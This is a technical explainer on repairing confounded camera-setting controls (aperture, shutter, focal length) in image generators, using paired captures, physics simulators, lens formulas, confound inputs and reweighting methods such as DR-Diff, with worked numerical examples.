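
*The First Controllable Bokeh Rendering Challenge at NTIRE 2026* describes the RealBokeh dataset, for which photographers captured about 4,400 scenes with one Canon camera and one zoom lens. They shot each scene at f/22, then at three randomly chosen apertures, and finally at f/2. Using a single camera prevents camera type from varying with aperture, but it also means the data contain no information about phones. Because the sequence always ran from narrow to wide apertures, any steady change in the light during it would correlate with aperture.

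Adding balanced photographs to an unbalanced archive weakens a confound but doesn't remove it, so the control still isn't repaired. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 photographs, 250 in each cell, to the invented two-aperture archive. Phones still take 73% of the f/2 pictures and 27% of the f/8 pictures, so the average blur is 4.7 pixels at f/2 and 2.3 at f/8, when it should be 7 and 1.75. Adding 460 photographs to each of the two rare cells instead brings all four cells to 480 and corrects the averages. The new photographs should show the same range of subjects as the old ones, or the subject will become a new confound.

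Other settings can also change during a deliberate capture. The EBB! dataset pairs photographs of the same scene taken at f/16 and f/1.8, and *AIM 2020 Challenge on Rendering Realistic Bokeh* (2020) notes that the photographers used the camera's automatic mode. The wider aperture lets in 79 times as much light, so the camera had to compensate with the shutter speed or the ISO. The compensation was apparently imperfect, since *BokehDiff* (2025) reports that pairs in the validation set differ in exposure. A model trained on such pairs could learn to change the brightness along with the blur. Shrivastava and colleagues used EBB! to check their signal-energy measure, so the exposure differences may have affected that check.

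Such datasets are also small. *Variable Aperture Bokeh Rendering via Customized Focal Plane Guidance* (2024) has 535 training scenes at four apertures, far fewer than a general image generator needs. Fortes and colleagues add that these collections mostly show still objects, because people and animals move between exposures. Most also vary only one setting. *Generative Refocusing* (Tuan Mu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that real datasets contain either a series of apertures or a series of focus distances, so a model can't learn from them how the two act together.

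This remedy assumes that nothing else changed between captures and that the scenes and devices resemble those users will request. If something else did change, the sweep will show an off-target response, such as brightness rising as the aperture opens. If the coverage is too narrow, the control will match new pairs from the same camera but not pairs from another camera.

### Simulating the settings

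Yuan and colleagues avoided repeated captures by simulating them. They prepared the training data for their Generative Photography model in three steps:

1. They chose 1,000 photographs for each control and had a vision-language model describe each one. Photographs for the blur control had to be sharp throughout, and those for the shutter control had to be well exposed with a wide range of brightness.
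2. For each photograph they drew five values of the setting at random from a continuous range and left them unordered, so that the network could not simply learn a steady zoom or fade.
3. They rendered the photograph at all five values with software based on the physics of cameras.

| Control | Range | How the software simulates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background blur | Blur parameter from 1 to 30 | Estimates a depth map, then blurs the background | The quirks of real lenses |
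| Focal length | 24 to 70 mm | Crops the centre of a 24 mm picture and enlarges it | Most of the extra background blur of a longer lens |
| Shutter speed | 0.1 to 1.0 on a relative scale | Scales the light and adds sensor noise | Motion blur |
| Colour temperature | 2,000 to 10,000 kelvin | Scales the red, green and blue channels | Each camera's own colour processing |

The network is a video generator that produces the five versions as five frames. All the frames share one description of the scene, but each has its own setting, and the network also receives the differences between the settings of neighbouring frames. Video generators already keep objects stable from frame to frame, which helps keep the scene the same.

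Yuan and colleagues scored accuracy by correlating the change across the generated frames with the change across simulated reference frames. Their model reached 0.86 for blur, 0.97 for focal length, 0.93 for shutter speed and 0.90 for colour temperature, compared with 0.20 to 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The data alone don't explain the gap, because a standard video generator trained on the same data reached only 0.37 for blur. Their own model fell to 0.76 without the differences between settings as an input, and to 0.68 when the training values were evenly spaced instead of random. Performance for shutter speed levelled off at about 1,000 photographs.

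The stated reason for the simulation is that one recorded setting per scene is not enough to learn what the setting does. That claim is too strong for average effects. The two-aperture archive has only one setting per scene, yet the adjustment formula recovers the correct averages from it because the camera was recorded and every combination of camera and aperture occurs. The claim is sound for edits to a single picture, since unpaired data cannot determine how one particular scene would change.

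### Errors inherited from the simulator

A network trained on simulated pictures learns the simulator's mistakes along with its physics. In the shutter simulation, a longer exposure makes the picture brighter but doesn't smear a moving car. The focal-length simulation crops and enlarges a 24 mm picture to imitate a 70 mm one, which multiplies the blur width by 70/24, or about 2.9. According to the lens formula, changing the focal length from 24 to 70 mm at the same f-number and focus distance multiplies it by (70/24)², or about 8.5. The simulated picture has the right field of view but only about a third of the correct blur width.

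The accuracy scores can't reveal such errors, because the same simulator produced the reference frames. Fortes and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because its reference pictures come from BokehMe, the rendering software they used to make training data. Yuan and colleagues also used BokehMe to make training data.

Real photographs can correct part of the problem. Tuan Mu and colleagues trained a blur model on different mixtures of data and compared its output with target pictures made from light-field captures, which record the direction of incoming light and so can be refocused later. They measured the difference with LPIPS, a perceptual distance where lower is better.

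| Training data | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Simulated blur only | 0.129 |
| Plus single real photographs | 0.116 |
| Plus real pairs | 0.097 |
| Plus both | 0.083 |

The real pairs helped more than the single photographs, as one would expect if a pair isolates the effect of the lens. However, the researchers searched for the blur level that best matched each target before scoring, so these figures measure how realistic the blur looked, not whether a requested level produced the right amount. The researchers also used the simulator to label many of the real pairs, which had no usable record of the blur level. They rendered each scene at many levels and recorded the one closest to the photograph. If the simulator blurs too little at a given level, those labels will be too high.

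Fortes and colleagues found smaller gains from mixing simulated blur with real photographs. The correlation between their blur control and the reference trend was 0.698 after training on simulated blur alone, 0.705 after training on real photographs alone, and 0.722 after training on both. Changing the network to tie each picture to a second version of the same scene raised the correlation to 0.902. The simulated blur provided the image pairs needed to train the changed network.

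Simulators are improving. Hou and colleagues rendered scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine with full three-dimensional geometry, because simpler renderers treat a scene as a few flat layers. They varied focus distance and aperture together, and kept all pictures from any one viewpoint together in either the training or the validation set. Simulation also requires relatively few photographs. *CameraMaster* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derived 78,000 training pairs from 2,000 photographs, covering seven controls in one model.

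The assumption is that the simulator includes every effect the control should produce. Comparing the model with real pairs tests this, particularly for effects missing from the simulation. For example, a shutter control that leaves a running dog perfectly sharp at half a second has failed, however closely it correlates with the simulator.

### Computing the blur instead of learning it

Shrivastava and colleagues took the aperture's effect out of the image generator. Their system first generates a picture that is sharp throughout and estimates the depth of every pixel. A second network then chooses the focus distance by finding the part of the picture most likely to draw attention. Finally, a lens model blurs each pixel over a disc of width

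blur = |d − d_f| / d × f² / (N × (s × d_f − f))

where d is the depth of the pixel, d_f the focus distance, f the focal length, N the f-number and s a learned scale factor. This is the earlier lens formula in another form, without the conversion to pixels and with s added to compensate for errors in the estimated depth or focal length.

The aperture enters only through N. Going from f/8 to f/2 multiplies every blur width by four, and since the sharp picture stays the same, the aperture control can't replace a large-camera picture with a phone picture. The training photographs still influence which scenes appear. The researchers trained the generator to make sharp pictures using photographs taken at f-numbers between 10 and 50, which probably include more landscapes and fewer portraits than usual. This bias is the same at every aperture setting.

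The system needed no paired photographs. The researchers filtered about 300 million stock photographs into two sets of about 1.5 million each, one sharp throughout and one with a blurred background. They removed smartphone pictures from the blurred set because phone software can add blur unrelated to the recorded aperture. During training, the system's sharp pictures had to resemble the first set and its blurred pictures the second.

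To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them in turn and repeated the aperture test:

| Version | Pairs in which blur moved the right way | Content consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Aperture as an ordinary input, no lens model | 57.51% | 88.51 |
| Lens model, focused at the average depth | 73.21% | 90.65 |
| Lens model with learned focus distance and scale | 93.91% | 92.34 |
| The same, but with only blurred photographs in the last stage of training | 82.50% | 90.04 |

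The score in the first row is close to that of Camera Settings as Tokens, so filtering the data alone did little to improve the control. The lens model made a large difference, but pictures could still be wrong even when its formula was correct. When the lens focused at the average depth, pictures were often already out of focus, which left less room for the blur to increase. Replacing the lens model with a slower, more detailed one after training raised the direction score to 96.89%.

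Shrivastava and colleagues list several limits. The supposedly sharp picture occasionally contains background blur, which the lens model can't remove. The scale factor has no direct supervision, so some pictures lack a good plane of focus. The depth map is too coarse for fine detail such as fur, which can blur along the edges of objects. Out-of-focus lights are always round. Tuan Mu and colleagues describe a related failure with glass, where a depth map usually records the window rather than the view behind it.

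The formula guarantees the correct ratio of blur between f/2 and f/8, but the absolute amount depends on the scale factor s and is learned from photographs. Doubling s roughly halves all the blur, so a test of direction or ratio will miss an error in s, but a comparison with real pairs will reveal it. The lens model also leaves exposure and noise unchanged, so "background blur at this aperture" would be a more accurate label than "aperture".

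This approach requires a setting whose effect can be calculated from quantities the network can generate. Echo time may qualify, because a network could generate maps of M₀, T₁ and T₂, and the scan at any echo time could then be computed from them with the signal equation. No such formula exists for a setting that changes what people choose to photograph.

### Holding the confound fixed

If the archive records the confound, the developer can train the model with it as a second input and hold that input constant while the user moves the control. In the two-aperture archive, a user who has chosen "phone" should then see the blur increase from 0.5 pixels at f/8 to 2 pixels at f/2, with noise and saturation unchanged.

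Leaving the camera input blank would restore the confound, so the interface should choose a camera when it creates the first picture and keep it for every later change of aperture. It should draw the camera at random according to how often each one appears overall, which gives the same average as the adjustment formula. Gaudi and colleagues' extra loss term and separate guidance weights can reduce the remaining interference between the camera and aperture inputs. As with adjustment, the developer should not hold fixed anything that the aperture setting itself changes, such as the exposure time under automatic exposure.

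The remedy assumes that the recorded confound accounts for everything that influenced both the setting and the picture, and that the data include every combination of camera and setting. A remaining confound would cause off-target changes when the tester varies the aperture with the camera fixed. For example, if saturation still rises as the aperture opens, something besides the kind of camera must have varied with the aperture, such as the time of day. Combinations with too few examples would give weak or distorted results, so the tester should examine combinations such as phones at f/8 separately.

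### Reweighting the archive

Reweighting makes rare combinations count for more during training. The developer multiplies the loss for each picture by

w = p(c) p(z) / p(c, z)

which is how common the combination of setting c and confound z would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the two-aperture archive every combination would make up 25% of the pictures if aperture and camera were unrelated. The common combinations make up 48% each, so their weight is 0.25 / 0.48 = 0.52. The rare ones make up 2% each, so theirs is 0.25 / 0.02 = 12.5. At f/2 the 480 phone pictures then count as 250 and so do the 20 large-camera pictures, which makes the weighted average blur 7 pixels. At f/8 it is 1.75.

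If the network receives only the aperture, these weights change its ideal solution from p(x | c) to p(x | do(c)). The developer needs the camera labels during training, but users don't have to specify a camera. If the network also receives the camera, the weights don't change its ideal solution. They only make a network with limited capacity use more of that capacity on the rare combinations.

Equalising the setting alone does not reduce the confound. The two-aperture archive is confounded even though it has 500 pictures at each aperture. Fortes and colleagues balanced their training photographs by blur level, but their control still failed on wildlife.

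Large weights make the result depend on a few pictures. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pictures that would give an average of about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the two-aperture archive, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (960 × 0.52² + 40 × 12.5²), so the 1,000 photographs carry only as much information as about 154 would, and 40 of them have half of the total weight. If one of the 20 large-camera pictures at f/2 shows a red barn, the model will treat red barns as 2.5% of everything photographed at that aperture. In the smaller invented archive with counts of 24, 1, 1 and 24, the weights are the same but the effective sample size is only about 8.

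Developers often cap the weights to increase the effective sample size. A cap of 1.9 raises it to about 820, but phones still make up 87% of the weighted pictures at f/2 and 13% at f/8. The average blur is then 3.3 pixels at f/2 and 2.7 at f/8, so the control changes blur in the right direction but by only about an eighth of the correct amount.

When there are many confounds, or continuous ones such as scene brightness, a developer can't calculate the weights by counting combinations and has to estimate them with another model. Errors in that model carry over to the control. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) reduces this dependence by adding a second model, which predicts what each case would look like at the desired setting. One example is generating celebrity photographs as they would look if everyone smiled. In the data, 56% of smiling faces wear lipstick, compared with 47% of all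 faces, so a model trained only on smiling faces generates too many faces with lipstick.

In the two-aperture archive, only 4% of large-camera pictures are at f/2. To apply the method to f/2, the program counts the loss on each of those 20 real pictures 1 / 0.04 = 25 times and subtracts 24 times the loss on a modelled version of it. For each of the 480 large-camera pictures at f/8, it adds the loss on a modelled f/2 version. It adds 480 modelled losses and subtracts 480, so errors in the modelled pictures cancel on average if the 4% is right. If the 4% is wrong but the modelled pictures are accurate, the result is still correct. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) uses the same combination for flow matching, a relative of diffusion.

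However, the weighting model and the prediction model can both be wrong. Luedtke and Fukumizu also assume that every confound was recorded, that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the setting, and that the recorded setting is the one actually used. Phones that always record "f/2" would violate the last assumption.

### DR-Diff

Weighted training normally means starting again from scratch. Sakurai and Yamanishi developed DR-Diff to correct a diffusion model that has already been trained. Its target distribution is p(c) p(z), in which setting and confound are independent, so the weights are those above. For each training picture, the program takes the old model's noise estimate ε̂_base and the true noise ε, and trains the new model to predict

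ε̃ = ε̂_base + η × w × (ε − ε̂_base)

where η is a step size. If ε* is the ideal estimate for that combination, a network that fits the corrected target exactly has an error of

(1 − η × w) × (ε̂_base − ε*)

The error shrinks as long as η × w is between 0 and 2, so Sakurai and Yamanishi's proof requires η to be below 2 divided by the largest weight. In the two-aperture archive, that limit is 2 / 12.5 = 0.16.

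| Choice of step and weights | Error left in common combinations | Error left in rare combinations |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.08, full weights | 96% | 0% |
| η = 0.16, full weights | 92% | 100%, with the opposite sign |
| η = 1, weights capped at 1.9 | 48% | 90%, with the opposite sign |

The last row shows the step that Sakurai and Yamanishi used in their experiments. On this archive, that step would overshoot in the combinations that most need correction and reduce their squared error by only 19%. A step of 0.08 would suit the archive better, because the old model is probably already good at the common combinations.

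The name refers to doubly robust estimation, which Luedtke and Fukumizu also use. Wrong weights do no harm on average if the old model is already perfect, and if it is wrong, the right weights move it in the right direction. Sakurai and Yamanishi call the property "pseudo" doubly robust. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any positive weights below the limit reduce the error to some extent.

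They tested the method on two artificial datasets of 5,000 points, requesting combinations of inputs that were rare in the training data. The two inputs shift a cloud of points in Causal Cluster, the simpler dataset, and control how far and how tightly a spiral winds in Swiss Roll. The score is a distance between generated and true points, where 0 is a perfect match. The table gives medians over 25 training runs.

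| Method | Causal Cluster | Swiss Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.73 | 4.79 |
| Ordinary model with guidance at a weight of 2 | 1.56 | 4.08 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.70 | 3.77 |
| DR-Diff | 0.72 | 3.66 |

DR-Diff matched weighted training after 40 further passes through the data, whereas training from scratch took 100 to 200. On Causal Cluster there was little to repair, perhaps because the effects of the two inputs add there and the ordinary model could extrapolate. Guidance doubled the error by pulling the samples towards common combinations. On Swiss Roll both corrections helped, but more than three quarters of the error remained. With random weights instead of estimated ones, the median on Swiss Roll improved only from 4.57 to 4.23, so good weights accounted for much of the gain.

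Two further tests used real data on law students and online comments. In both, DR-Diff generated extra examples to retrain a classifier whose error rates differed between groups. Among students who failed the bar exam, the original classifier wrongly predicted a pass for 90% of white students and 39% of the others. Retraining with the generated examples narrowed this gap from 51 percentage points to 44. Duplicating the misclassified students' records instead narrowed it to 31, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. These were single runs, and they tested the usefulness of the generated data rather than the accuracy of a control. None of the experiments involved images, so it is still unknown whether DR-Diff can repair a camera or scanner control.

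Like the adjustment formula, plain reweighting and DR-Diff both assume that there is no unrecorded confound and that overlap is full. If there is an unrecorded confound, a comparison with real interventions will still show a wrong effect, even though the weighted data look perfectly balanced.

### When a combination never occurs

Reweighting can only use pictures that are in the archive. Suppose the two-aperture archive lacked its 20 phone pictures at f/8. All the f/8 pictures would then come from large cameras, and their average blur would be 3 pixels instead of 1.75, however the developer weighted them. At f/2, the weights could still produce an even mix of cameras and an average blur of 7 pixels. Moving the control from f/8 to f/2 would therefore increase blur, as it should, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4. It would also raise noise by 1.5 grey levels, because half of the pictures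 would switch from large cameras to phones.

Training would produce no error message, so a developer should calculate the average weight beforehand. The average is exactly 1 when every combination occurs. Here it is only 0.76, because the missing combination should have made up 0.49 × 0.49 = 24% of the target. If a separate model estimates the weights, its errors can also move the average away from 1, so the counts in the confound table are still necessary.

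If the training data has no pictures of a combination such as "phone at f/8", the developer needs new photographs, a simulator or a formula, or else has to remove the combination from the interface. Adding the camera as an input, or using a second model like the one in DoubleGen, can still produce a picture for that combination, but the result is an extrapolation.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice of repair depends mainly on how the setting and the confound came to vary together, and on whether the archive contains the necessary combinations of the two.

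| Route | If every combination occurs | If combinations are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, such as dim light and high ISO | Add scene brightness as an input, or reweight | Photograph the missing combinations, such as high ISO in daylight |
| Bundled equipment | Add the device as an input and lock it | Compute or simulate the effect, or limit the slider to settings the device has |
| Compound setting | Add the second setting as an input | Take pictures that vary both settings, or use a formula |
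| Selection | Weight each picture by 1 divided by its chance of being kept | Recover the discarded pictures |
| Wrong records | Correct the records and rebuild the confound table | The same |

Correcting the records is the first step, because extra inputs and weights are only as accurate as the records behind them. If the records are correct and every cell has a few hundred pictures, adding the confound as an input is usually the simplest repair. Reweighting is more useful when users should not have to specify the confound. If a cell has only a few dozen pictures, collecting more will often help more than any weighting scheme.

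In the earlier example, an editor discarded nine tenths of the dim scenes at f/8, leaving 25 of 250. Giving each remaining scene a weight of 10 restores the original count but does not recover the darkest scenes. For a compound setting, the easiest repair may be to relabel it, for example as "aperture with automatic exposure".

If a control fails and nobody can identify the confound, adding inputs or reweighting the data will not help. A formula or new captures still can. The climate simulations with randomised carbon dioxide are an example of new data helping, although in that case the confound was known and the existing data could not separate its effect from that of carbon dioxide.

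### Tests to rerun after a repair

Each repair makes some tests easier to pass without making the control correct, so the tester needs others that the repair did not touch.

| Repair | Test that becomes less informative | Test to run as well |
|---|---|---|
| New paired captures | Pairs from the same scenes or camera | Pairs of new scenes, taken with another device |
| Simulated data | Agreement with the simulator | Real pairs, including effects the simulator lacks |
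| Lens formula | Direction of the blur | Amount of blur in real pairs, and the edges of hair and glass |
| Confound as an input | Sweeps with the confound specified | Sweeps with it left blank, and each rare combination |
| Reweighting | Balance of the weighted data | Real interventions, and each rare combination |

The developer should also repeat the original sweep with the same prompts, seeds and guidance weight, and subtract the old slope from the new one for each prompt. This pairing removes much of the variation between scenes. The sweep should include the model's other controls, because sample weights that balance aperture across cameras can unbalance focal length across subjects. If the repair changed the best guidance weight, the developer should remeasure the response table at the new weight.

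The repair is likely to worsen the model's score on a random share of the archive, as in the two-aperture example, so a developer who automatically keeps the version with the lowest validation error would discard the repaired model.
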